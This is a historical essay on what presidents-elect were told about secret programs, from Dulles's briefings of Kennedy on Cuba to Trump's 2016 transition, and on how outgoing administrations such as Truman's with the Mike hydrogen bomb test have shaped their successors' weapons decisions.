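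Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, briefed Kennedy twice before the election, for more than two hours in July and for half an hour in September. His notes mention Cuba only as one trouble spot among many. In early August Nixon took Dulles aside and asked whether Kennedy was hearing about the Cuban project. Dulles answered, in effect, that he was telling Kennedy a little but not too much. Nixon replied, "Don't tell him anything. That could be dangerous."

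In October Kennedy's staff issued a statement, which he had not seen, calling for help to the Cuban exiles who opposed Castro. Nixon assumed that Kennedy had learned of the secret plan from the CIA and was exploiting it. To protect the plan, he used the last debate to attack the proposal as "dangerously irresponsible", although he privately supported something very close to it. In 1962 he charged in a book that Kennedy had known about the plan all along, which Kennedy's White House and Dulles denied.

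The files mostly support the denial. Helgerson found no record that Dulles described the plan to Kennedy before the vote. A CIA memorandum of 15 November 1960 calls its new draft "much more detailed and operational" than the material for the candidates in July, so Dulles may have hinted at something. There was less to reveal in July, when the project consisted almost entirely of propaganda and political work, with some planning for guerrilla teams of two or three men. On 3 November, five days before the election, the CIA first proposed a conventional landing by exile forces to the committee overseeing covert action, which rejected it.

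In later campaigns the CIA generally told candidates nothing about covert action or its most sensitive ways of collecting intelligence until after the election. This keeps secrets from the loser, but it also means that either candidate may unknowingly promise or condemn something the government is already doing.

Dulles and Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, flew to Kennedy's house in Palm Beach, Florida, on 18 November. Bissell spent 30 to 45 minutes on the terrace outlining the plans for Cuba. The briefing papers covered guerrilla groups inside Cuba, a possible sea and air landing by exiles, and a contingency plan for open American intervention. Some people in the CIA already believed that an exile force would fail without American troops. It is unclear whether Dulles and Bissell meant to tell Kennedy that.

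Bissell told Helgerson three decades later that the operation "had acquired a considerable momentum and could not just be turned off and on". Bissell and Dulles felt they had to inform Kennedy, but they avoided asking him to approve or reject it. Dulles wrote in 1961 that the purpose of the briefing was "merely to acquaint him of its existence". Kennedy listened, asked some questions and committed himself to nothing, which was the proper response because he had no authority yet. Bissell and Dulles compared impressions afterwards, decided that his attitude was favorable on the whole, and went on planning.

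Many books say that Kennedy went further. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who wrote a history of the administration, described a second briefing on 29 November at which Kennedy told Dulles to carry the work forward. Helgerson concludes that this briefing never happened. Dulles's calendar for that day lists ten appointments, none with Kennedy. Eisenhower did attend a meeting on Cuba at the White House that day, and he wanted the planning to continue. When Helgerson asked Schlesinger about the briefing, he joked that he had been misinformed.

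Kennedy received a full briefing on 28 January 1961, eight days after his inauguration. He let the preparations continue and asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to examine the military plan, but he did not approve an invasion until April. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, Castro's forces defeated them within three days, and Dulles lost his job that November. The Palm Beach briefing was not much to blame, since Kennedy had almost three months in office to ask harder questions.

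### Our missiles and theirs

Kennedy also asked Dulles, "Where do we ourselves stand in the missile race?" The CIA could estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but the Pentagon held the figures and plans for American ones. Dulles refused to answer for both sides and said the Defense Department "was the competent authority on this question". He urged the White House at least twice, once in speaking to Eisenhower, to let Defense Secretary Thomas Gates brief Kennedy. The White House refused until the end of August.

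The subject was then at the center of the campaign. Kennedy claimed that the Soviets were pulling ahead, and a February 1960 National Intelligence Estimate gave him some support. It warned that, under existing American plans, the Soviet Union would have its best chance of gaining a decisive advantage in 1961. Such estimates normally describe only the foreign side, and Helgerson thinks this one was as close as the intelligence agencies ever came to a net assessment, a comparison of both sides' forces. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had far fewer long-range missiles than the agencies had projected.

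Those satellites were themselves a secret American program. Kennedy and his running mate, Lyndon Johnson, each asked Dulles what would replace the U-2, the spy plane the Soviets had shot down in May. Dulles replied that work on new aircraft and satellites was going reasonably well, and told the White House he would say no more unless it instructed him to. A reconnaissance satellite had already flown in August.

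After the election, Eisenhower controlled what Kennedy learned. On 17 November his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, recorded that Dulles could tell Kennedy about each CIA operation only after the president approved it. Eisenhower had cleared two subjects for the Palm Beach briefing, Cuba and "certain reconnaissance satellite operations of a covert nature". Bissell's notes for the trip covered much more, including Tibet, Venezuela and the spy plane that became the SR-71. When Helgerson showed him the list in 1993, Bissell laughed and said that nobody could have covered it all before the inauguration.

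The CIA could brief Kennedy on satellites because it helped run them. It had no such role in American missiles, so a president-elect needed the Pentagon's cooperation to hear about those.

### From Johnson to Obama

Kennedy disliked the intelligence reports that came in with his other papers, and in June 1961 CIA analysts started a short daily paper for him alone, the President's Intelligence Checklist. Vice President Johnson did not know it existed, because one of Kennedy's aides had ordered that he get it "under no circumstances." The CIA's director, John McCone, introduced him to it the morning after Kennedy's assassination, and over the next few weeks also told him about covert operations and the successor to the U-2. The Checklist became the President's Daily Brief in December 1964. Sitting presidents still receive it, and the CIA later gave it to presidents-elect too.

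As a candidate in 1968, Nixon heard one general review of world affairs, on 10 August at Johnson's ranch in Texas, where CIA director Richard Helms spoke for about 15 minutes. After Nixon won, the CIA built a secure reading room in the basement of his New York campaign headquarters and delivered daily briefing papers to his secretary in sealed envelopes marked for his eyes only. On 2 December his new national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told CIA officers that Nixon did not intend to read anything a senior aide had not looked at first. Kissinger did not know what had happened to the papers already delivered. He ruled that future ones would need his approval to reach Nixon, so the CIA could deliver them without the president-elect ever seeing them.

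Jimmy Carter wanted more from his briefings, and the book's chapter on him is titled "In-Depth Discussions with Carter". After he won in 1976, the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, briefed him on sensitive human sources and technical collection programs. The historian Christopher Andrew cites these in his foreword as an example of what the book cannot reveal, and asks what the "exotic and closely-held methods" were. They were American secrets, and some may have involved costly machines, but they were ways of spying on other countries rather than weapons.

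By the 2000s an overview of covert action was a normal part of the transition. The CIA's head of operations briefed George W. Bush on every program ten days before he was sworn in. Barack Obama and Joe Biden received a similar overview in early December 2008, and their senior advisers later received more detailed briefings. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, wanted to "clear the air" because the agency's interrogation of terrorism suspects had become a political issue.

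### Trump in 2016

For the 2016 election James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, who oversaw all the intelligence agencies, wrote ground rules meant to keep the briefings out of party politics. If one candidate asked for an extra subject, the other would learn of the request and get the same offer. Before the election, the briefers would not discuss policy or the agencies' own operations, and would refer policy questions to Obama's national security adviser. Clapper also insisted, though the written rules did not require it, that career officers brief the candidates, not political appointees like himself.

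The lead briefer, a career CIA analyst named Ted Gistaro, chose eight topics. Helgerson's *Getting to Know the President* lists them as Russia, China, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Syria together, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, and cyber threats. Obama added a ninth, counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies. Before the election, Donald Trump received four hours of briefings in two sessions, and Hillary Clinton, a former Secretary of State, took one session.

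Trump was the first president since the briefings began who had never served in government or the armed forces. He received 14 briefings during the transition, starting a week after the election, and could see the same President's Daily Brief as Obama. "He touched it," Gistaro said. "He doesn't really read anything." But Trump listened, asked questions and liked maps and satellite pictures. After the first session on North Korea, he asked for a second.

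Trump got no briefing on covert action until several weeks after he took office, which Helgerson calls a significant departure from the practice under Bush and Obama. On 7 December, the CIA's deputy director had instead described all the programs to Vice President-elect Mike Pence and Michael Flynn, the incoming national security adviser. Helgerson gives no reason for the omission. For his first weeks in office, Trump had full authority over covert operations that his vice president knew far better than he did.

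Trump's relations with the agencies also broke down over Russia. On 6 January 2017 the intelligence chiefs told him that Russia had interfered in the election, and he and his team did not dispute the evidence. The FBI's director, James Comey, stayed behind to warn him about a private file of unverified allegations against him. When news of the file leaked, Trump blamed the agencies and asked on social media whether Americans were living in Nazi Germany. He spent the first ten minutes of his next briefing complaining to Gistaro that the agencies were out to destroy him. Clapper had kept political appointees out of the regular briefings, but the quarrel still affected the career officers who gave them.

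### The summary that the law requires

For most of this history, no law required anyone to share secrets with a president-elect. Congress enacted the *Presidential Transition Act of 1963* in March 1964. Before then, the new president's party paid for most of the transition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transition Act* (2024). The act originally authorized up to $900,000 per transition for expenses such as offices, staff and travel, and left secret briefings to the sitting president.

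Congress changed that after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Following a recommendation of the commission that investigated them, the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* added a clause calling for a "detailed classified, compartmented summary" of particular threats to national security, "major military or covert operations", and any open decisions about using force. The "relevant outgoing executive branch officials" prepare the summary, and the winner is to receive it "as soon as possible" after election day. The 2004 text named the "President-elect" as the recipient, but since 2022 it has been the "apparent successful candidate", a term with its own rules for disputed elections.

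This law goes well beyond the custom that Truman began. It covers American operations as well as foreign threats, which is close to the G-3 information that Eisenhower missed, and the winner no longer depends entirely on the sitting president's goodwill. But the duty is still loose. The clause puts no single official in charge, sets no deadline in days, and doesn't say who should check that the summary is complete, so the outgoing officials decide what counts as "major". It appears in the part of the act on orientation for new appointees, just after training in personnel management.

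The act also urges the winner to submit names for senior national security posts soon after the election, so that investigators can finish background checks before the inauguration. A clearance granted after these checks does not put its holder on the access lists. Before October, the act requires representatives of the sitting president and of each candidate to negotiate the terms on which transition staff may see agency employees, buildings and documents.

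### Where a weapons program can drop out

The CIA's introduction to Helgerson's *Getting to Know the President, Fourth Edition* describes Truman's custom as classified briefings "on foreign developments", and the briefings are still mostly about those. A president-elect hears about North Korea's missiles from the intelligence agencies, but learns about American weapons from the Pentagon, the Energy Department's nuclear agency, or the outgoing president in person. Each has its own rules, and none has a briefing tradition like the CIA's.

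The 2004 clause connects these channels when a weapon is about to be used. It would have covered the atomic bomb in April 1945, when the bomber group was preparing to leave for the Pacific, but Truman would not have received the summary, because it goes to the winner of an election and he took office when Roosevelt died. The clause works less well for a weapon still in development. In November 1980, when Reagan beat Carter, the F-117 was seven months from its first flight. It was not a foreign threat or part of any operation, and no decision to use force depended on it. If the clause had been law then, officials could have complied whether or not they included the aircraft in the summary.

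The clause may cover some cyber weapons and not others. A president-elect should hear about one that the CIA is using in a major covert action, because the clause covers such operations. It does not clearly cover a similar weapon that the Pentagon is holding in reserve for a war, even though the two might do the same damage to the same network.

An outgoing president can fill any of these gaps by talking to the winner, but the meetings on record offer little sign that this happened. Truman deliberately kept to generalities when he met Eisenhower. When Johnson and his advisers met Nixon on 11 November 1968, Helms recalled, "nobody knew what was wanted or expected." Dulles would have told Kennedy more in 1960 if Eisenhower had approved and there had been time. Nobody had the job of bringing up American weapons that the CIA did not run.

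In Helgerson's account of 2016, James Mattis, the incoming Secretary of Defense, received detailed intelligence briefings on Iraq, Syria, Russia, China and the Islamic State group, all about other countries' forces or foreign wars. Helgerson's book is about the intelligence agencies, so Mattis may also have had Pentagon briefings on American programs that it doesn't mention, though it was up to the Pentagon whether to give them.

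After the inauguration, Trump's team could ask about the programs itself, but it had few people in place to do so. Two months into his term, the Senate had not confirmed any deputy secretaries, undersecretaries or assistant secretaries in the national security departments. Robert Work, Obama's Deputy Secretary of Defense, stayed on until July 2017. His post is one of the two that can now admit White House staff to special access programs. Flynn, the adviser entitled to ask about all of an agency's programs at once, resigned after 24 days.

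## Can an outgoing administration commit its successor to a weapon?

A president keeps every power of the office until noon on 20 January, even after voters have chosen someone else. In those last weeks he can test a weapon, sign a war plan or start a covert operation, and his successor inherits the results. In 1952, the first hydrogen bomb test was due in the last days of the campaign between Eisenhower and Stevenson, and some of Truman's scientific advisers asked the administration to leave the test to the winner.

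### An 82-ton experiment

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear weapon, uses an atomic bomb to fuse atoms of heavy hydrogen, which can release hundreds of times more energy. Truman first heard of such a weapon in October 1949, just after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, according to John Correll (2015), a former editor of *Air Force Magazine*. On 31 January 1950 Truman asked three senior officials whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and they thought so. "In that case, we have no choice," he said, and ordered the work to go ahead.

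Truman's scientists did not yet know how to build a hydrogen bomb. In early 1951 the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed the design that worked, which used the energy of an atomic bomb to squeeze a separate container of hydrogen fuel before igniting it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' quarrel over the weapon, treats this idea as the turning point. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb, now considered it a technical certainty and joined the work because he thought the United States had to win the race.

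The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons, planned to test the design at Enewetak, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a series called Ivy. The device, codenamed Mike, stood 20 feet high and weighed 82 tons, so no aircraft could carry it. Officials expected to need about 18 months after a successful test to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. They scheduled Mike for 1 November, three days before the election.

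### The advice to wait

In the spring of 1952, Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to look for new approaches to disarmament. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, chaired the group. The others were Vannevar Bush, who had organized American science for the war; Allen Dulles, then deputy director of the CIA; John Dickey, the president of Dartmouth College; and Joseph Johnson, the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. McGeorge Bundy, a young Harvard professor, became their secretary.

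At a meeting on 6 May, Bush suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised the same. Most disarmament plans failed because the Soviets would not let foreign inspectors into the country. Bush thought this one needed no inspectors because the United States would know if the Soviets broke their promise. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he offered the idea only as an illustration. John Ferguson of the department's planning staff doubted the proposal would be useful. The United States had always insisted that inspection must come first, and he feared that an agreement without it would lead many people to think inspection was not essential.

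By September the panel had turned Bush's illustration into formal advice to postpone the test. According to Galison and Bernstein, the panel argued that nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing it, so a test ban would in effect ban the weapon, and that the United States would be safer if neither side had it. An agreement might still be possible as long as nobody had tested one.

The consultants also thought the decision belonged to the next president, and Bush felt this strongly enough to raise it with Acheson himself. In 1954, at the hearing that cost Oppenheimer his security clearance, Bush testified that he had thought it utterly improper to hold the test just before an election and leave the new president responsible for a completed test. He also believed the test had ended the chance of the only kind of agreement with the Soviets that he thought possible.

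Bethe also wanted a delay, but his concern was political. In September he wrote to Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that 1 November was too close to voting day. According to *Bethe Argues Against MIKE Test* (2012), he considered the weapon inevitable by then and was not trying to stop it. A delay of a week would have largely met his objection, whereas Bush needed several months so that a new president could take office, hear the arguments and approach Moscow.

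### Why the test went ahead

The panel found almost no support. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the hydrogen bomb for the strategic and political power they expected it to bring. Henry Smyth, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission who had opposed the weapon in 1949, was now thinking about how to use the test for psychological effect. Some also feared what the Soviets might already have. In August Teller wrote that American work had been much too slow for seven years and that the Soviets might have "advanced much farther along the road than we have".

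Other officials wrote in the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) that they saw no necessary connection between the election and the panel's work or American disarmament efforts at the United Nations. They thought the United States held the initiative in those talks, and they wanted to keep disarmament from becoming a partisan issue.

Truman had approved the test on 10 September, but Galison and Bernstein write that he tried to move it past election day to keep it out of the campaign. Advisers at the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that even a short postponement would waste too much, and he gave way. He had full legal power to order a delay, but a military task force was already in the Pacific to carry out the test, and the people advising him on the consequences of a delay had planned the operation.

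Dean made one last decision without waiting for Truman. On 30 October, the day before the shot by Washington time, he informed the National Security Council that the device needed more enriched uranium and less plutonium than the president had authorized. He judged that the change fell within Truman's approval because the new mix had nearly the same cost and value for weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Approval for Ivy* (1952) includes Dean's teletype of the same day telling the task force commander to use the extra material and go ahead. The council's secretary noted that Truman "is being advised".

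Even close allies knew little about the coming hydrogen test. *Advance Notification to the United Kingdom and Canada* (Arneson, 1952) records that on 24 October Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, told a British and a Canadian diplomat to expect two tests in early November. He gave them no hint that one would be of a hydrogen device, and they did not ask.

The task force fired Mike at 7:15 a.m. on 1 November, the afternoon of Friday 31 October in Washington. In its report to Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission (1952) estimated the yield at 6 to 12 million tons of TNT, more than it had expected. It equated the destructive effect to that of at least fifty Hiroshima bombs. That multiple is smaller than the ratio of the energies because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy. Elugelab, the island where the device had stood, was missing. A pilot had died collecting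 samples from the cloud. Truman read the report around noon on 2 November and did not keep a copy.

News of the explosion leaked almost immediately despite an attempted blackout, but the hydrogen bomb never became a campaign issue. Eisenhower won the election two days after Truman read the report.

### The manager's office at Augusta

Truman wanted Eisenhower to know at once. Dean wrote Eisenhower a Top Secret letter dated 7 November, and on 11 November the Commission's secretary, Roy Snapp, took it to him at the golf club in Augusta, Georgia, where he was on vacation. *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, by the Commission's official historians, Hewlett and Holl, reconstructs the meeting from Snapp's memorandum. Snapp carried a pistol to protect the letter and waited in the manager's office, with the doors open and golfers outside.

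Eisenhower first asked whether it would work for private companies to build reactors producing both electricity and plutonium, as an industrialist had suggested to him. Then he read that the United States had set off "the first full-scale thermonuclear device" and that an island had disappeared. Snapp told him that a bomb an aircraft could carry was at least a year away, and explained why.

The news troubled him. He told Snapp that he supported research but saw no need "for us to build enough destructive power to destroy everything". He also thought that fear of the Russians should not drive American foreign policy. He was firmest about secrecy, and objected when he heard that the Commission planned to announce that the series had included thermonuclear experiments. He relented when Snapp assured him that the Commission had used the same words after its 1951 tests.

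President-elect Eisenhower had nowhere to keep classified papers, so he turned down the Atomic Energy Commission's written report on the weapons program and asked for a briefing in New York. Within ten days the commissioners met him at his hotel with a book of large cards showing the size of the stockpile in 1945, its current size, and projections for 1956 and 1966. Even if Eisenhower served two terms, he would leave office five years before 1966. The card on Mike, the first full-scale hydrogen device, gave only its height, width and weight.

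Truman waited thirteen days in 1945 for a proper account of a bomb that would be ready in a few months. Eisenhower heard about the Mike test a week after his election and ten weeks before his inauguration, from an official who could answer technical questions. But nobody asked him for a decision, because Dean was reporting a test that had already happened. In the historians' account, Snapp does not mention that a government panel had wanted to leave the decision about the test to Eisenhower.

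The outgoing team left the next public statement on thermonuclear weapons partly to Eisenhower. In a letter of 20 December, Dean (1952) asked the civil defense agency not to issue guidance that mentioned the weapons, and wrote that any further government statement should come from "the President, the President-Elect or both". Truman spoke first. In his last message to Congress, on 7 January, he said that the tests had opened a new era of destructive power.

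### Would waiting have changed anything?

In a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, Bundy wrote that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed". He pointed out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, made a related argument based on the test dates. Bundy was judging advice he had helped to write as the panel's secretary, but York had spent the 1950s building the weapons in question.

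The dates support the advocates of delay on one point, that postponing the Mike test would have been fairly safe. In March 1954, in the Bravo test, the United States first exploded a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. The Soviets tested a true two-stage bomb twenty months later, in November 1955. If postponing Mike by six months had pushed Bravo back by the same amount, the United States would still have been more than a year ahead. Truman's officials could not know this, and they knew that a Soviet spy, Klaus Fuchs, had seen the early hydrogen bomb research at Los Alamos.

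It is much harder to show that waiting would have prevented the weapon. Preventing it would have required Eisenhower to propose a ban, the Soviets to accept it, and both sides to comply.

Eisenhower's remarks at Augusta suggest that he would have listened. But he was under pressure to support the hydrogen bomb. The day after his inauguration, the acting chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee told him about a long staff study arguing that the Commission had lacked enthusiasm for the weapon. By July he had made Lewis Strauss, one of its first champions, the Commission's chairman. In the spring of 1954, after fallout from the Bravo test had sickened Japanese fishermen and set off protests abroad, Eisenhower seriously considered a moratorium on tests. Strauss, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs opposed it, and in June Eisenhower reluctantly agreed with them. He might have been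 bolder in early 1953, before any Soviet thermonuclear test, but he would have heard much the same advice.

The Soviets had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and in August 1953 they set off a device with a yield of 400 kilotons. Its design was cruder than Mike's and was not copied from it. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow after Mike to look for traces of it, but a chemist poured the sample down the drain by mistake. Without Mike, the August test would probably have happened anyway, unless Moscow had already agreed to a ban. After Stalin died in March 1953, that decision would have fallen to a new leadership, and nobody can say what they would have decided.

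A ban would also have had to define what it prohibited. Two weeks after Mike, the task force exploded King, a bomb that used only fission and was about forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. King was somewhat more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953, so analysts could not have identified the kind of bomb from the size of the blast. They would have had to collect radioactive debris, which they were able to do, but Bush's promise would still have needed more technical agreement than its simplicity suggested.

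I think the claim holds only in a modest form. Bethe's proposed delay would have spared the campaign a risk that never materialized. Bush's would have done little harm and given Eisenhower a real choice, though he would probably still have tested Mike in 1953. Bush's complaint about responsibility does not depend on any of this, because he thought a new president should make such a decision himself even if the result would be the same.

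Mike did not commit Eisenhower to a usable weapon either. Officials turned the 82-ton experiment into a bomb during his presidency, with his approval and his administration's money. But after Mike, he could no longer propose a ban before either country had tested a thermonuclear device, and the Soviet test of August 1953 made that loss much harder to make up for.

### A war plan for the next president

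Eight years later, as Eisenhower prepared to leave office, he wanted to stop each military service from planning its own nuclear attack, and he said he did not want to leave that muddle to his successor. In August 1960 he approved a joint planning staff in Omaha, Nebraska, under the general who ran the Air Force's bombers. The staff worked through the election campaign to produce SIOP-62, the first version of the plan for general nuclear war, named for the fiscal year it was meant to cover. The Joint Chiefs approved it on 2 December 1960, about seven weeks before Kennedy's inauguration, and it took effect in April 1961.

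Formally, this committed Kennedy to very little. He could order a new plan at any time, and his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, soon began work on one with more options, which replaced SIOP-62 in the summer of 1962.

During those first months, though, SIOP-62 was the only plan the forces had trained to carry out. When the Soviets and East Germans closed the border in Berlin in August 1961, some of Kennedy's advisers found the plan so massive and inflexible that they sketched a smaller strike. Kennedy had the authority to order an alternative, but drawing up target lists and flight routes and training crews takes months, and a crisis can come sooner. Kennedy replaced Eisenhower's plan in about eighteen months, but the staff in Omaha kept writing new versions of the SIOP until 1992.

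### Two missiles on one day

On 16 August 1968 the United States made the first flight tests of the silo-launched Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon. Both missiles were designed to carry multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send warheads to several targets. Lyndon Johnson had already announced that he would not run again. He was about to announce arms talks with the Soviets, but their invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days later ended his plans for the talks.

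The MIRV test program was only five months old when Richard Nixon took office, and testing was the easiest stage at which to stop the weapons. Each country could watch the other's test flights with radar and see several warheads separate, so a ban on tests could be checked from outside, much like the one Vannevar Bush had suggested in 1952. A ban on the weapons after testing would be far harder to police, because satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile.

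Nixon had well over a year to propose a limit on MIRVs. Many senators urged him to, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution asking him to seek a mutual freeze on deploying new strategic weapons, including MIRVs. He kept testing them, and the Air Force began to deploy the Minuteman III that June. The first strategic arms agreements, in 1972, put no limit on MIRVs. The Soviets began testing their own in 1973, and their larger missiles could eventually carry more warheads each. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

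Nixon could still have stopped the program for most of his first two years, although Johnson's tests are sometimes described as having made it irreversible. The tests did make stopping more awkward, because a president who halts a successful program has to explain why. Nixon chose not to stop it, partly because he expected to need the weapon as a bargaining chip.

### Implants that needed an order to stop

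Covert action gives an outgoing president a different kind of influence, because a signed finding does not expire. In June 2017 Greg Miller, Ellen Nakashima and Adam Entous reported in the *Washington Post* that Barack Obama had approved such a finding in response to Russian interference in the 2016 election. It authorized American agencies to plant cyber weapons in Russian infrastructure that the United States could set off in a future confrontation. The operation was still being planned when Obama left office. Their account relies on unnamed officials, and neither government has confirmed it.

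According to those officials, the decision to use the implants would belong to Donald Trump, but the agencies did not need his approval to continue placing them. He would have had to order them to stop, and the reporters' sources had seen no sign that he had done so.

Legally, this is one of the weakest commitments a president can leave a successor. Trump could have ended the operation with a signature, without a vote in Congress or a treaty partner's consent. But he first had to know about it, and he had no covert action briefing until several weeks after his inauguration. Until then, an operation that Obama had started could continue without anyone making a decision.

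The implants would be harder to withdraw than the finding. If Russian technicians discovered one, they could study it, repair the network and perhaps plant something similar in an American network. The successor would then face a Russian reaction he could not undo, whether or not he had endorsed the operation.

### Clinton leaves missile defense to the winner

On 1 September 2000, nine weeks before the election to choose his successor, Bill Clinton announced at Georgetown University that he would not authorize deployment of a national missile defense, a system of interceptors meant to destroy a small number of incoming missiles in space. He left the decision to the next president, roughly as Vannevar Bush had wanted Truman to do. The program was public, and Congress had made it national policy in 1999 to deploy such a system as soon as technology allowed.

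Clinton said he did not have enough confidence in the technology. Interceptors had missed their targets in two of three attempts, most recently in July. He also weighed the effect on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. To have the system working by 2005, the Pentagon needed to start building a radar on an Alaskan island the following spring, which meant awarding contracts before Clinton left office. Russia would have objected to the radar as a breach of the treaty.

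Research and testing continued after Clinton deferred deployment of a national missile defense, so the next president lost some time but inherited a working program and an Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that was still in force. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that he would leave the treaty, ordered deployment a year later, and had the first interceptors in Alaska by 2004. Clinton's restraint did not prevent deployment, but it left Bush responsible for the decision and free to redesign the system before building it. If Al Gore had won, he could have kept the treaty without having to tear down a radar.

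Clinton had an easier decision than Truman. His missile defense system had just failed a test, and his critics could not plausibly claim that Russia or North Korea would gain a decisive lead in the next few months. Truman's advisers believed that their device would work and that the Soviets might already have one.

### What a successor cannot undo

These cases suggest, as a rough test, that a president's commitment binds a successor if undoing it requires the agreement of someone outside the new administration. The Soviets would have had to agree to give up their hydrogen bomb after 1953 and their MIRVs after 1973, and they had no reason to do so without getting something in return. But outgoing presidents are only partly to blame for these Soviet weapons. The Soviet hydrogen bomb program was already years old when the United States tested Mike, and the first Soviet MIRV test came five years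 after Johnson's tests, with Nixon in office for nearly all of that time.

A new president also cannot undo the knowledge gained from a successful test. Before the test of November 1952, skeptics could still hope that the two-stage design would fail. Afterwards hundreds of Americans knew that it worked, and a president who stopped the program would have had to assume that the Soviets could find the same design.

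Organizations are hard to abolish. Closing one disperses people who would take years to reassemble, and it angers the members of Congress whose constituents work there. The Omaha planning staff lasted because no other group could do its job. Livermore opened in September 1952, two months before the Mike test, to work on thermonuclear weapons. It was so new that the chart of weapons plants shown to Eisenhower in New York left it out, but it still designs warheads today.

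Signed documents bind a new president less than they appear to, although the nuclear war plan SIOP-62 did limit Kennedy until he had a replacement. Unspent money is the least binding, because Congress can hold it back until the next president takes office, as it did with the B-1 bomber in 1976.

An outgoing administration can influence its successor's weapons programs through the plants it has already begun building. By late 1952 Truman had begun a huge expansion of the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. Snapp told Eisenhower that the Commission had assured supplies of ore for only half of the eventual capacity. Eisenhower was pleased with the expansion and finished the plants. The United States had around a thousand nuclear weapons when he took office and more than eighteen thousand when he left, though he had told Snapp that there was no need for enough to destroy everything.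 Eisenhower approved that growth year by year, but Truman's plants made it cheap and easy.

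## When have new presidents stopped, redirected or speeded up a secret program?

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program ten months after he took office. Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber five months into his term but kept funding secret research on stealth aircraft. Ronald Reagan later bought both the B-1 and stealth aircraft. Barack Obama reportedly sped up a cyber operation against Iran that George W. Bush had asked him to keep. In 2017 Donald Trump inherited a similar effort against North Korea's missiles.

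Officials' papers and sworn testimony cover Nixon's decision in detail, and Carter announced his at a press conference. Most of what the public knows about the two cyber operations comes from anonymous officials.

### Nixon's review

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. In 1969 the Army did the research at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and could produce the weapons at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. The public knew that the program existed, and criticism of it was growing because of the war in Vietnam, where American forces used tear gas and herbicides.

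Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked for the review of his own department's weapons. On 30 April he wrote to Henry Kissinger that he was increasingly concerned about the programs, the policy behind them and how they looked to the public. On 28 May, acting in Nixon's name, Kissinger (1969), in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, ordered a study by the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the president's science adviser, due by 5 September. The Pentagon was late with its part, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, and Kissinger gave everyone another month.

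Scientists outside the program also advised the White House. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, sent him studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). A letter to Kissinger in the Meselson Archive (1969) reports that a group discussing the coming study wanted a thorough debate before the administration took a public position. In October the science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed a presidential science panel's advice to give up offensive biological weapons and destroy the stocks.

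The staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defense officials, summarized the study for a meeting on 30 October. They wrote that the country had no coherent policy on these weapons. Germs were cheap and highly toxic, but nobody could reliably predict or confine their effects. An army attacked with them would take a long time to notice, strike back and infect the enemy. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Kissinger chaired the meeting, and the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) lists people from State, Defense, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and four other offices.

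Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the memorandum that Kissinger sent Nixon on 17 November. It gave Nixon four options: keep both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, keep only the incapacitating kind, give up the weapons but continue research for both attack and defense, or limit research to defense, with just enough offensive work to avoid being surprised by an enemy. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted the last option, and Kissinger recommended it.

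Nixon opened the council's meeting the next day by calling this an unpleasant subject "about which we have little real knowledge". General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the program as a cheap deterrent that cost $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. He said Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years. Later in the meeting he admitted that the Chiefs cared less about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Laird wanted to renounce biological warfare. He complained that its opponents also opposed chemical weapons, which he thought the country needed as a deterrent, so giving up biological weapons would help him defend chemical ones. Mauroni also thinks Nixon's purpose was to keep and modernize the chemical weapons.

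On 25 November Nixon announced at the White House that the United States would renounce biological warfare and dispose of its stocks. Kissinger issued the order the same day in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). He told Laird to recommend how to dispose of the weapons, and told the director of central intelligence only to keep watching other countries' programs.

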